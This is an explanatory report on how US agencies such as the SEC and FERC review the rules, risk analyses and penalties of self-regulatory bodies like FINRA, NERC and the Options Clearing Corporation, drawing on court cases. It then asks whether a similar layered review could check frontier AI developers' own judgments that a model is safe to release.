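# How US agencies review self-regulatory organizations, and whether the same structure could review AI developers' risk determinations

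## Private rule-makers, the agencies above them, and AI developers' risk judgments

In several American industries, a private body called a self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes the day-to-day rules and punishes companies that break them, under a government agency's supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Within the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the companies that run the high-voltage power grid. The rules of both FINRA and NERC carry the force of law.

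Agency supervision separates an SRO from a trade association with a code of conduct. Moot, a former general counsel of FERC, observed in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* (2010) that people use "self-regulation" loosely, for anything from having no rules at all to bar associations that police their own lawyers. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) lists three features of supervised self-regulation: companies cannot opt out, the industry pays for it, and the agency can direct or veto what the SRO does.

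### Why Congress lets an industry write its own rules

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress wrote the arrangement into federal law, and in 1934 it required stock exchanges to register as SROs. Dealers who traded outside the exchanges tried a voluntary association, but only about 1,700 of some 6,000 joined, and in 1938 Congress provided for an official one. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) lists cost among Congress's main reasons. Lawmakers in 1938 feared that policing every dealer directly would require more branch offices, more public money and "a minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law." They also thought trading practices were complicated enough that people close to the business should help write and enforce the rules.

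FINRA (2023) told a House committee that it operates at no taxpayer expense, funded by fees from its members and from users of its services. It regulates more than 3,300 firms (Government Accountability Office, *Securities Regulation*, 2024). Its budget has reached roughly $1.5 billion, according to *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing*, a trade-press article reposted by PIABA, a group of investors' lawyers. For comparison, the SEC's entire 2024 budget was about $2.1 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation*, 2025).

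Thomas's earlier *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) describes a fast and a slow track for changing FINRA's rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision first needs public comment and approval, which often takes a few months.

Congress adopted the model for electricity much later, in 2005. NERC's designers borrowed heavily from the SEC's version, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) by First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC. A rival bill would have let FERC write the grid's standards itself. Moot recounts that opponents of the bill argued that the work was too technical and laborious for FERC, and that Canada and Mexico, which share the grid, would not want a US agency setting its standards.

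The obvious danger is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. An SRO knows its industry because it works closely with it, but that closeness also creates ties to the people it regulates. An SEC study in the early 1960s concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that their policing weakens without SEC oversight. In 1996 the SEC brought proceedings against FINRA's predecessor over dealers who had colluded on prices. The SEC was particularly troubled that the body's regulatory staff were not independent of the Nasdaq market, which the same body ran. A critic at the Cato Institute argued that expertise is wasted on a regulator with no incentive to make rules that benefit investors.

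FINRA also has critics who find it too powerful. At a House hearing in March 2026, Representative Lisa McClain complained that it writes binding rules, investigates people, fines them and can end their careers, and that it has outgrown the role Congress intended. Rozen reported in *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes* (2026) that industry representatives and investor advocates at the hearing both wanted stricter SEC oversight.

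Much therefore depends on the agency, which can have large powers and seldom use them. SROs sent the SEC 1,014 proposed rule changes in 2006 and 1,143 in 2007. According to Moot, the SEC rejected about 12 percent on procedural grounds and disapproved none on substance. The SEC may be rubber-stamping proposals, or SROs may withdraw or fix the ones they expect it to disapprove. Individual cases are more informative than these totals, which are consistent with both explanations.

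### Four layers

Decisions in both industries pass through the same four layers.

| Layer | Finance | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Member firm | Broker-dealer | User, owner or operator of the high-voltage grid |
| SRO | FINRA | NERC, with regional bodies that do part of its work |
| Supervising agency | SEC | FERC |
| Court | Federal court | Federal court |

A fine gets further review only if someone objects or the agency steps in. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. NERC must file each penalty with FERC, together with the record of the case, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after filing. Under the U.S. Code, the company has 30 days to ask for review, FERC can also start a review on its own, and FERC may affirm, change or cancel the penalty.

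The agency generally has to approve rules before they bind anyone. The SEC may rewrite a rule it dislikes. FERC may not rewrite a standard, but it can remand it (send it back to NERC for reconsideration) or issue a directive, which orders NERC to submit a new or changed standard on a specific matter.

A single dispute can be reviewed twice, because the agency reviews the SRO's action and a court normally reviews the agency's. The two reviews can use different tests. Congress set the terms of the agency's review in the securities and electricity statutes, while the Administrative Procedure Act generally governs the court's review.

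### How closely a reviewer looks

A standard of review is the rule for how closely a reviewer examines another body's decision and when the reviewer may overturn it. These standards range from deciding everything again to barely examining the decision.

Suppose a private body of engineers sets a 20-ton limit for trucks on an old bridge. Its file has two inspection reports, an older one describing heavy rust and a newer one describing light rust. The engineers relied on the older report and never mentioned the newer one. A haulage company appeals, and the official who hears the appeal reads the file and thinks 26 tons would be about right.

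Under *de novo* review, she decides the question afresh without deferring to the engineers, so the limit becomes 26 tons. Courts now review questions of law this way. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute from 1984 until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

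A little further along the scale, the official still makes up her own mind but gives the engineers' view some weight. She credits their experience with rusting steel, trims her figure and settles on 23 tons. FERC's review of NERC sits somewhere near here. Congress told FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, which is less than a presumption that NERC is right. On a standard's effect on competition, Congress told FERC not to defer at all. (FERC, unlike the bridge official, could not write in its own number.)

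Past that point, the reviewer no longer substitutes her own judgment. Courts accept an agency's factual findings from a formal hearing if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. A reasonable person could believe the older inspectors, so the finding of heavy rust stands even though the official believes the newer ones.

Arbitrary-and-capricious review, also called "hard look" review, examines the reasoning that led from the facts to the choice. Under this standard, the official may not replace the engineers' 20-ton limit with her own figure, but she cancels the limit and remands it because they ignored an inspection that mattered. They can set the limit at 20 tons again if they explain why they trust the older inspection.

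The leading case on hard-look review concerned cars. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal road-safety officials had acted arbitrarily when they scrapped a rule on passive restraints, the airbags and automatic belts that protect people who do nothing to buckle up. The officials had not adequately explained why. The Court described four ways to fail:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider;
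- entirely overlooking an important aspect of the problem;
- giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence;
- reaching a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

Later courts have added detail, which the Congressional Research Service has summarized. A court judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave for it, and bare conclusions do not count as reasons. A decision can also fail because the agency did not address an objection. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly answered one.

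Hard-look review is narrow in theory, but in practice it can take a lot of work, because an agency that fears reversal has to document everything. Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar whom Moot quotes, wrote that some agencies had concluded they could not issue a major rule in less than ten years.

At the deferential end of the scale, the bridge official checks only whether the engineers had the power to set a limit. Because they did, the official upholds the 20-ton limit, whether or not they explained it well. Federal courts defer even more on some decisions. For example, they presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action against a suspected offender.

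A single case can require more than one of these standards. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must first decide *de novo* whether the agency had legal authority to act, and only then ask whether it acted reasonably. The same reviewer may defer on engineering questions but owe no deference on legal ones.

### Rules, penalties and predictions

Much also depends on what the agency is reviewing. A general rule governs the future conduct of a whole industry. FERC considers whether a NERC standard is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest," and the companies that will have to follow the standard can argue about it beforehand. If the standard turns out badly, NERC and FERC can change it.

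A penalty concerns one company's past conduct, which witnesses and records can help establish. The reviewer asks whether the company did what it is accused of, whether that broke a rule, and whether the punishment fits. Congress requires NERC's penalties to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to give some credit for efforts to put things right.

A risk prediction concerns an event that has not happened and may never happen, so the reviewer relies on test results and expert inference. Hindsight helps less than one would hope, because years can pass without an accident even if the forecast was careless, and an accident can happen even if it was careful. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are sometimes particularly deferential to an agency's scientific or technical predictions. Most of what FINRA and NERC submit to the agencies above them consists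 of rules and penalties, in which the predictions are implicit. The 20-ton limit, for example, is a rule based on a forecast about steel.

### What a developer decides about its own model

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has to make its own forecast before it releases a model. It usually starts with its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. According to Thomas's summary, the risks that developers single out include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act dangerously on their own.

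A risk determination is the developer's own conclusion that a model's risk is acceptable, or that its safeguards are sufficient, for a given use or release. The developer typically starts by testing the model's capabilities, for example by measuring how much it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It then describes its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for misuse, and reports how well they worked when testers tried to bypass them. It uses this evidence to decide whether to release the model, release it with limits, or wait.

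Thomas imagines a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer must then submit further test results, and if those are inadequate, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. Deciding whether the further results are adequate is harder than comparing a score with a threshold, because it requires judging what unknown users will manage to do with the model.

The developer makes that judgment about its own product while competing with close rivals. Thomas reports that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release, and that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." These facts don't prove any particular determination wrong, but they are reasons to want someone else to check.

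It is harder to say how much that reviewer should defer. Moot argued that FERC should defer to NERC because of NERC's expertise, its mandate from Congress, its open process for writing standards, and its accountability to the people who must live with them. A developer judging its own model has the expertise but no comparable mandate, and it usually does the work in private. Several proposals in 2026, including one from Google, would put a FINRA-style body and a federal agency above the developer.

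How closely does a supervising agency examine a self-regulatory organization's decisions, how far does it defer to them, and what happens when the two disagree? Would the same layered structure suit outside review of a frontier AI developer's judgment that its own model is safe enough to release?

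## How the SEC reviews rules: the options clearing house's capital plan and FINRA's bond data service

Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets out how the SEC reviews an SRO's rule changes, and section 19(c) lets the SEC rewrite an SRO's rules, a power FERC lacks. In 2017 and 2022, a federal appeals court faulted the SEC for approving rule changes without doing enough work first. The 2017 case concerned a plan by the clearing house for stock options to raise capital, and the 2022 case concerned a FINRA service for distributing data on new bonds.

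### From filing to decision

An SRO generally has to file changes to its rulebook, bylaws and many of its stated policies with the SEC before putting them into effect. SEC staff check whether a filing is complete and clear enough for outsiders to comment on, and they can reject it if it isn't. Otherwise they publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and usually take comments for 21 days. Most changes draw no comments, according to an audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General, *SRO Rule Filing Process* (2008).

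Once a proposed rule change is published, the SEC has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve it, disapprove it or open formal proceedings. In those proceedings, the SEC tells the SRO the possible grounds for disapproval and gives it a chance to respond. The proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. Since 2010, a change has counted as approved if the SEC misses a deadline.

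The SEC took all 240 days available after publication to decide on FINRA's bond data proposal. It published the proposal on April 8, 2019, and extended the first deadline on May 22, a day before it expired (SEC, *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action*, 2019). It opened proceedings on July 1 and extended them in October (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 to a Proposed Rule Change*, 2019). Staff approved the proposal on December 4.

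A rule change must be consistent with the Act and the SEC's own regulations. Judge Robert Wilkins listed the main requirements for a FINRA rule in *Bloomberg L.P. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. The rule must aim to protect investors and the public interest, its fees must be reasonable, and it may not burden competition more than the Act's purposes justify. The SEC must also consider efficiency, competition and the raising of capital.

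If the SEC finds that a rule change is lawful, it must approve the change, even if it would have preferred a different rule. An SRO with several lawful options can therefore choose among them. But an SEC regulation gives the SRO the burden of proving that its choice is lawful. If the SEC cannot find that the change is lawful, it must disapprove it.

SEC staff make most of these decisions on the commissioners' behalf. Someone who objects can petition the commissioners, who consider the proposal afresh (*de novo*). The objector can then go to a federal appeals court, which checks whether substantial evidence supports the SEC's findings and whether its decision was arbitrary or capricious.

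More than half of all rule changes take the fast track described earlier, which doesn't require SEC approval. An SRO can use it for changes that interpret an existing rule, set a fee or concern its own administration. If the SEC suspends a change within its 60-day window, the change has to go through the full procedure. Fast-track changes can still be important, since fees can matter a great deal to the people who pay them.

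Section 19(c) allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules on its own initiative, after it has published its plan and let interested people comment orally and in writing. The SEC has seldom used this power. Between 1975 and 1989 it adopted a handful of rules this way, mostly to open up trading that exchanges had restricted. In 1988 it tried to stop exchanges from listing companies that diluted existing shareholders' votes, but the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 1990 because it regulated corporate governance, which Congress had left to the states. In practice, the SRO drafts the rules, and the SEC accepts them, refuses them or persuades the SRO to change them.

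### The options clearing house's capital plan

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, typically shares, at a fixed price by a fixed date. When investors trade options on a US exchange, the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) steps between the two sides and guarantees the trade. OCC is itself an SRO and is the only clearing house for these options. At the time of the dispute, the options traded on twelve exchanges. Five of those exchanges owned OCC in equal shares, and the other seven had to use it but had no stake in it.

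OCC earned its money from clearing members, the firms that settle trades for customers. Each year it charged them enough to cover its expected costs plus a cushion, and refunded what was left over. In 2014 it began to review its capital, and eventually decided that the $25 million it had was too little to absorb business, operational and pension losses. It calculated that it needed another $222 million immediately, plus $117 million that it could call on in an emergency. Separate funds worth billions of dollars covered the risk that a trading firm would default.

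Under OCC's capital plan, its five owners paid in $150 million and promised more if capital ran low. In exchange they got dividends. OCC had previously returned all its leftover fees to the clearing members, but under the plan about half went to the owners. The SEC (2019) recorded dividends of about $17 million for 2015, $25.6 million for 2016 and $32.5 million for 2017. Those are annual returns of roughly 11, 17 and 22 percent on the $150 million, although the dividends also paid the owners for their promise of more capital.

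Two of the exchanges that owned no part of OCC objected, along with a clearing member and the trading firm Susquehanna. They argued that the dividends overpaid the owners, giving them an unfair advantage over rival exchanges, and that customers would pay higher fees.

SEC staff approved the plan in March 2015, about seven weeks after OCC filed it. The objectors petitioned the commissioners, who reviewed the plan *de novo* and approved it again in the SEC's *Order Setting Aside Action by Delegated Authority* (2016). The commissioners justified the size of the dividends briefly, saying that OCC's board, with the help of "independent outside financial experts," had determined that their size was reasonable for the costs and risks the owners were taking on.

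The objectors went to the D.C. Circuit and won in *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017). Chief Judge Merrick Garland found nothing in the SEC's order to show who these experts were, how the SEC knew they were independent, or what analysis they had done. The SEC did not appear to have seen the experts' work, and at the hearing its lawyer said the SEC did not rely on it.

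The SEC argued that it could trust OCC's process instead. Directors representing the clearing members had bargained with directors representing the owners, and a supermajority of the board had voted for the result. Garland was unimpressed by the bargaining because the owners could veto certain proposals, only four of the nine directors representing clearing members had voted yes, and the exchanges outside the ownership group had no directors. If a board vote were enough, the SEC could approve nearly anything that OCC proposed.

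The SEC also argued that the plan's formula guaranteed reasonable dividends because it divided the leftover fees in fixed proportions. The court considered this circular. Giving the owners half is reasonable only if half is a reasonable share, and the SEC had never examined why the share should be half.

The SEC had been just as trusting about the amount of capital. An outside consultant had analyzed OCC's risks, and OCC had modeled its possible losses to set its capital target. The SEC accepted the target because OCC "represents that it used various measures and took a methodical and reasoned approach." This part of the case most resembles an AI developer's risk determination, because OCC had forecast what might go wrong in its own business and decided how much protection was enough. The SEC approved the forecast without any sign that it knew who the consultant was or what the analysis contained.

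The court found three more faults. The SEC had found that the plan would generally lower fees, but it counted only the initial charges and ignored the refunds that clearing members would lose. It also wrote that both refunds and dividends would stop if OCC drew on the owners' emergency money and failed to repay it within 24 months. Under the plan, refunds would stop permanently but dividends could resume. Finally, the SEC took OCC's word that it had followed its own bylaws.

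The judges sent the case back because the SEC hadn't decided whether the dividends were too high, and they didn't decide that question themselves. The Act allows approval only if the SEC itself finds that the change is consistent with the law, and the SEC had in effect left that finding to the organization that wanted the change. The court had objected to something similar in 2010, when it threw out another approval that rested on the "self-serving views" of the regulated organizations.

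The ruling allowed the SEC to check OCC's work instead of redoing it. Garland wrote that the SEC should have "critically reviewed OCC's analysis or performed its own." In the earlier truck bridge example, the official may rely on the engineers' inspection reports, but she has to read them. The case also shows that the label on a review can be misleading, since the commissioners called theirs *de novo* but accepted OCC's answer to the central question without checking it.

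### What the SEC did the second time

A court that remands a decision to an agency can either vacate (cancel) it or leave it in force while the agency tries again. The D.C. Circuit left the capital plan in force because the SEC might be able to approve it again after a proper analysis, the objectors themselves had called unwinding it a "logistical nightmare," and the SEC and OCC promised that they could still unwind it later.

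Both sides then spent more than a year sending the SEC evidence. OCC hired a consulting firm to defend the rate of return, and the objectors hired an accounting professor to attack it. An agreement between the two sides also let the objectors see most of OCC's confidential papers. In 2016 the SEC had cited the board's approval as a reason for confidence, but the papers showed that some OCC directors had raised concerns about the plan, including that the dividend was too high for the size of the investment.

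On February 13, 2019, the SEC disapproved the plan because OCC had the burden of proof and the SEC found that it lacked the information to tell whether the dividends were excessive or whether the plan had harmed competition.

The other ground was the bylaws, in which OCC had promised to tell the exchanges outside the ownership group promptly about any board business that its executive chairman considered competitively significant. OCC told them nothing about the capital plan before adopting it. It argued that the duty began only if the chairman actively decided that something was significant, and that he had not done so. It also argued that its interpretation deserved deference because the bylaws gave the board authority to interpret them.

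The SEC replied that deference to the board had limits. In 2002 OCC had asked permission to serve exchanges that owned no stock in it, and the SEC had agreed partly because OCC promised to keep those exchanges informed. The board could not now interpret that promise in a way that contradicted OCC's stated purpose for it. The SEC wrote that the protection was "illusory" if the chairman could avoid the duty by never thinking about the question.

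In 2016 the SEC had accepted OCC's assurance that it had followed its bylaws and had declined to look further into the board's conduct. The SEC reached the opposite result after the court's ruling made it look at the same facts again, and by then the plan had been operating for almost four years. The approval procedure has strict deadlines, but the commissioners took eleven months to review the staff's decision, the court took another eighteen, and the SEC then took eighteen more.

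### FINRA's bond data service

The second case concerned access to basic facts about new corporate bonds, such as the issuer's name, the interest terms and the payment dates. A trading platform needs these facts before it can list a bond. Underwriters, the firms that bring new bonds to market, choose whether to pass them to data companies. Bloomberg usually got them first and dominated the business of selling them. Its competitors had to piece them together from several sources, often during the first hours of trading, when many investors want to buy and sell.

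In October 2018 an SEC advisory committee recommended that FINRA collect the data and sell it to everyone on equal terms. FINRA interviewed eleven firms, including data vendors, underwriters and trading platforms, and reported the same problem. It proposed requiring underwriters to report 32 facts about each bond before trading began. Subscribers would pay $250 a month for their own use of the data or $6,000 a month to pass it on to others. Commenters wanted more evidence for these fees, so FINRA withdrew them and said it would file new ones separately. It would launch the service only if the new fees were adopted.

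Bloomberg, which stood to lose business, opposed the proposal. After SEC staff approved it, Bloomberg petitioned the commissioners, who also approved it. They found in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action* (2021) that the service should not burden competition unnecessarily. Bloomberg then appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which rejected most of its objections.

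Relying on *Susquehanna*, Bloomberg first objected that the SEC had again taken an SRO's word. Bloomberg said FINRA's claim that a problem existed was based on anonymous complaints from Bloomberg's rivals. The D.C. Circuit replied that the cases were nothing alike. The advisory committee had found the problem before FINRA began its own study. The committee's 23 members, who included investors, dealers, underwriters and data vendors, had agreed unanimously, and their names and meeting transcripts were public. The SEC had compared FINRA's findings with this evidence, whereas it had no independent evidence to compare with OCC's claims.

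Bloomberg also argued that a FINRA service would drive out private competitors. The SEC had admitted that the effect on competition was "uncertain," but it predicted that the service would not replace the private ones, because customers already wanted more data than FINRA planned to collect and underwriters could go on supplying it to whomever they liked. The court accepted this prediction despite the uncertainty because the SEC had explained why the harm would probably be small. Substantial evidence, the court explained, can be less than what is needed to show that a fact is more likely than not.

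The court also disagreed that FINRA had escaped review of its fees. FINRA would have to file them publicly, and even if they took effect on filing, the SEC could suspend them and reject them if they proved unreasonable.

The SEC had failed to answer Bloomberg's complaint that FINRA neither estimated the cost of building and running the service nor explained why it couldn't. Bloomberg had warned that agencies could approve attractive programs "heedless of their pricetags" and later approve whatever fee was needed to keep them going. The SEC responded that the cost would be clearer once FINRA had built the system, and that it would refuse the fee if the cost proved too high to pass on to subscribers.

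The judges found this answer inadequate. If the SEC later refused the fee, FINRA would already have spent the money, perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and its member firms would have to cover whatever subscribers didn't pay back. The SEC had not addressed that possibility, so the judges held that its approval was arbitrary and capricious.

The court held only that someone had raised a serious objection and that the SEC had to give a reasoned response. It did not hold that the service was too expensive, or that the Act required the SEC to include FINRA's costs in a cost-benefit analysis. It remanded the decision without vacating it because the SEC could fix the fault by analyzing the costs and explaining who would bear them if the SEC rejected the fee.

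In December 2022 the SEC invited statements on the cost of FINRA's bond data service. The next month FINRA sent a letter of three and a half pages, estimating that the service would cost about $1.3 million to build and $700,000 a year to run. Bloomberg responded that the true cost was at least seven times higher, and economists it hired reported that they could find no basis for checking FINRA's numbers. FINRA sent more detail in April 2024 and suggested that it was better placed than outsiders to estimate its own costs. Bloomberg L.P.'s *Proposed Rule Change to Establish a Corporate Bond New Issue Reference Service* (2024), a letter to the SEC that July, called this a demand for blind trust, which the court had condemned in *Susquehanna*.

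An estimate that outsiders cannot check leaves the SEC in much the same position as before, even though Bloomberg is not neutral and FINRA probably knows its own computer systems better than Bloomberg does. Almost two years after the ruling, the SEC had still not decided. As of March 2026, the web page for the SEC's *Order Setting Aside Action by Delegated Authority* listed no decision after the remand, but the page also omits the December 2022 invitation and may be missing other documents.

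### How often the SEC refuses

The inspector general's figures from 2008 are the best public count of refusals. The totals given earlier for 2006 and 2007 include only rule changes that the SEC approved or that took effect on filing, so rejections and withdrawals are additional to those totals.

| Outcome | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC approved | 479 | 511 |
| Took effect on filing | 535 | 632 |
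| SEC rejected as incomplete, unclear or improperly filed | 127 | 138 |
| SRO withdrew | 96 | 46 |
| SEC disapproved on substance | 0 | 0 |

Moot's figure of about 12 percent matches the number of rejections divided by the number of changes that went through. Rejections were about 10 percent of all the filings in the table in both years.

The SEC Office of Inspector General described a good deal of bargaining over proposed rules, so the lack of disapprovals may not mean that the SEC was rubber-stamping them. SEC lawyers regularly discussed pending changes with SRO lawyers. If staff found a problem after publication, they might ask the SRO to withdraw the filing. They had reason to prefer this because the law at the time required long formal proceedings before the SEC could disapprove a filing. An SRO that expected to lose could withdraw and file a better version, and the statistics would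 then show one withdrawal and one approval. FINRA did something similar in public when it dropped its proposed data fees.

Delays are also consistent with bargaining. The SEC missed the statutory deadline for approval in 8 of 15 cases that the auditors examined. An agency that approved everything automatically would have little reason to be late, although the SEC may have been slow or short of staff. The auditors picked these cases by judgment rather than at random, so the proportion may not hold for other filings. They also found that the division had no policy for when to ask for a withdrawal, reject a filing or disapprove it.

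Other audits reached mixed conclusions. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Commission Review of Self-Regulatory Organization Rules* (1998) called the process efficient and effective. In 2012 GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that the SEC regularly reviewed FINRA's rule changes, but that some other parts of FINRA's work received little or no oversight. *SEC Watchdog Sees Room For Improvement In Rule Reviews* (Hanson 2016) reported that a 2016 audit by the inspector general found seven areas that needed improvement, including the SEC's records of why it rejected changes. Poor records make it harder for outsiders to tell how difficult an approval was to get.

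The SEC sometimes refuses on substance, as in 2017, when it turned down two exchanges that wanted to list bitcoin funds. On routine changes, the withdrawals and regular contact between lawyers suggest that refusals are rare because of negotiation rather than indifference. But the SEC and an SRO can negotiate without anyone checking the SRO's evidence. The SEC approved OCC's plan without seeing the analysis behind it, even though the plan had determined opponents and the commissioners reviewed it themselves.

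Courts rarely catch such mistakes. Bloomberg L.P. counted more than 1,500 rules from FINRA and its predecessor that the SEC approved between 1996 and 2022, and found no other case from those years in which a court had sent one back. Among the many thousands of rules from all SROs, it found five or six remands. Bloomberg concluded that a rule has to be extremely defective for a court to send it back. Another explanation is that few people have both a reason to sue and the money to do it. Susquehanna and Bloomberg had both and could afford years of argument, but a bad rule that costs a million investors a few dollars each may never face such an opponent.

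## How the SEC reviews a FINRA penalty: the Lykos examination case

In December 2021 FINRA barred Thomas Lykos, a lawyer, from the securities industry after finding that he had cheated on a qualification exam. In July 2025 the SEC found that FINRA had not proved the cheating, although Lykos had broken other exam rules, and it reduced the bar to a suspension that ended the same day. The SEC could check the facts more easily here than with the options clearing house's capital plan, because the exam was over and cameras had recorded most of it.

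### The exam

In February 2018 Sanders Morris Harris, a brokerage firm, hired Lykos as general counsel and chief compliance officer. He had more than 20 years of experience in the industry and had once been an SEC enforcement attorney. To keep the compliance job, he had to pass the Series 24, an exam for people who supervise brokers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Thomas J. Lykos, Jr* (2025), he failed in April, the firm temporarily removed him as compliance officer, and its chief executive told him he had three chances to pass.

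He tried again on July 20 at a commercial test center. Staff gave him two dry-erase boards and two pens, and he agreed on screen to rules that banned outside help and allowed unscheduled breaks only for the restroom. The video shows him taking notes on a board, then writing on his driver's license and between the fingers of his left hand.

Around noon he got up to leave. A proctor asked for his license, and he pointed back toward the exam room as if he had left it there, although it was in his jacket. He returned to his desk, licked a finger, rubbed the writing off the license and went out with his left hand in his pocket. He was gone for 24 minutes, and no camera covered where he went. He later said he had rested in an office at a bank in the same building because he was in pain from dental surgery.

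When he came back, a proctor noticed a business card in his jacket and told him to throw it away. He tore it in half, and nobody kept the pieces. He answered one new question, spent about 14 minutes going over earlier ones and changed two answers. Later he wrote on his forearm until he noticed the camera above his desk. When a proctor wanted to photograph his hand at checkout, he first tried to lick and rub it clean. He had passed the exam, and he asked her not to report him because his job depended on it.

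### FINRA's case

FINRA accused Lykos of receiving assistance during the exam and of breaking the exam's rules of conduct. After a two-day hearing, a FINRA panel found against him on both points.

In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Thomas John Lykos, Jr* (2020), the panel admitted that it had no direct evidence of outside help, but said this was only because Lykos had gone where there were no cameras. It found the circumstantial evidence compelling. He had hidden his writing from the proctors and taken a break that the rules forbade. Right after the break he changed two answers, the only ones he changed in almost four hours.

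The panel also did not believe Lykos. He said he had written on his hand because the pens were dry, but he never asked for another pen and had used one without trouble for the first five minutes. He had told investigators that he might have made notes about exam subjects on a business card at the bank, but at the hearing he said that, on reflection, he had not.

Lykos pointed out that only one of his two changes produced a right answer, and that he got 12 of the next 20 questions wrong. The panel replied that a person can break the rule without cheating successfully, and that Lykos had not yet seen those later questions when he took his break. He also complained that FINRA had not called the bank employee or anyone from the test center as a witness. The panel answered that FINRA had no power to make them testify, and that nothing suggested Lykos had tried to call them himself.

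FINRA's sanction guidelines recommend a bar as the standard penalty for only three violations, including cheating on a qualification exam. The panel barred Lykos from working for any FINRA member in any capacity. He appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which upheld the decision in December 2021. The bar began only then because FINRA does not enforce a panel's penalty during an internal appeal, according to its *Adjudications & Decisions*.

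### What the SEC has to decide for itself

Sections 19(d) and 19(e) of the Exchange Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, give the SEC its powers over individual penalties. An SRO must notify the SEC of every final penalty. The person it punished normally has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can also start one itself. Meanwhile, the penalty stays in force unless the SEC suspends it. This arrangement later led to a constitutional challenge in the Alpine case.

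Under section 19(e), the SEC asks three questions about a disciplinary case:

- Did the person do what the SRO found?
- Did that conduct break the rules the SRO cited?
- Are those rules consistent with the purposes of the Exchange Act, and did the SRO apply them that way?

The SEC decides from its own reading of the record whether the violation more likely than not occurred, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. In the truck bridge example, the official would reread both inspection reports and decide for herself how rusty the bridge was, without having to ask whether the engineers' view was reasonable.

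The SEC can decide a case on the papers from FINRA's hearing, and it denied Lykos's request for oral argument. It defers to FINRA on whether a witness was telling the truth, because the people who hear a witness can watch how the witness behaves, which a transcript does not show. For example, the SEC (2020) independently reviewed the record in the case of Newport Coast Securities, a firm whose brokers had traded excessively in 21 customers' accounts, but it gave "considerable deference" to FINRA's finding that the customers were credible.

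### Why one charge held and the other failed

The charge of breaking the conduct rules was easy to uphold because Lykos admitted most of it. He conceded that he had taken a break for something other than the restroom and had tried to hide the writing on his body. He called his conduct "deceptive" in his brief to the SEC.

On the charge of receiving assistance, Lykos conceded only that the break had given him an opportunity. The commissioners accepted that FINRA could prove cheating with circumstantial evidence, but they found too many gaps in the evidence. FINRA had made no finding about what he wrote on his fingers. Nobody knew what he did at the bank, and the employee whose office he used told FINRA that she had not been in a position to watch him. It was also unclear whether he had written on the business card. After he returned, he answered or changed his answers to three questions and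 got only one right.

FINRA's panel and the SEC had the same record but disagreed about how much to infer from the missing 24 minutes. The panel thought Lykos should not benefit from a gap he had created by leaving. The SEC wanted some evidence of what had happened during it. The SEC's approach seems to fit better with the standard of proof, which requires cheating to be more likely than not, although the suspicion was strong and the panel's inference was not absurd.

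In its opinion, the SEC did not mention deferring to the panel's judgment that Lykos was not credible. It did not need to reject that judgment, because disbelieving Lykos's account of his break would not establish what he did. In the Newport Coast case, by contrast, FINRA believed its witnesses, and their testimony was itself evidence of the violation.

### The SEC can lower a penalty but not raise it

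If the SEC upholds a violation, it considers whether the penalty is "excessive or oppressive" or puts an unnecessary burden on competition. If so, it may "cancel, reduce, or require the remission of" the penalty, but it cannot increase it. The SEC also considers whether the penalty is remedial (protects the public) or merely punitive. It uses FINRA's sanction guidelines as a benchmark but is not bound by them.

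FINRA had barred Lykos because a bar is standard for cheating. The SEC rejected the finding of cheating but still considered the remaining violations serious. Lykos had received the rules twice by email before the exam and agreed to them on the day, and he had concealed what he was doing. But he had not directly harmed customers, and the misconduct was brief. Three commissioners chose a suspension that ended on the day of the decision, July 18, 2025. The fourth, Caroline Crenshaw, dissented.

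By then the bar had been in force for three years and seven months. The SEC had received the last brief in June 2022, and the commissioners had repeatedly extended their deadline, including by 90 days in the SEC's *Order Extending Time to Issue Decision* (2023) and by another 90 in its *Order Extending Time to Issue Decision* (2025). The suspension therefore lasted as long as the wait. If the commissioners had decided that six months was right, he would already have served about three years too many.

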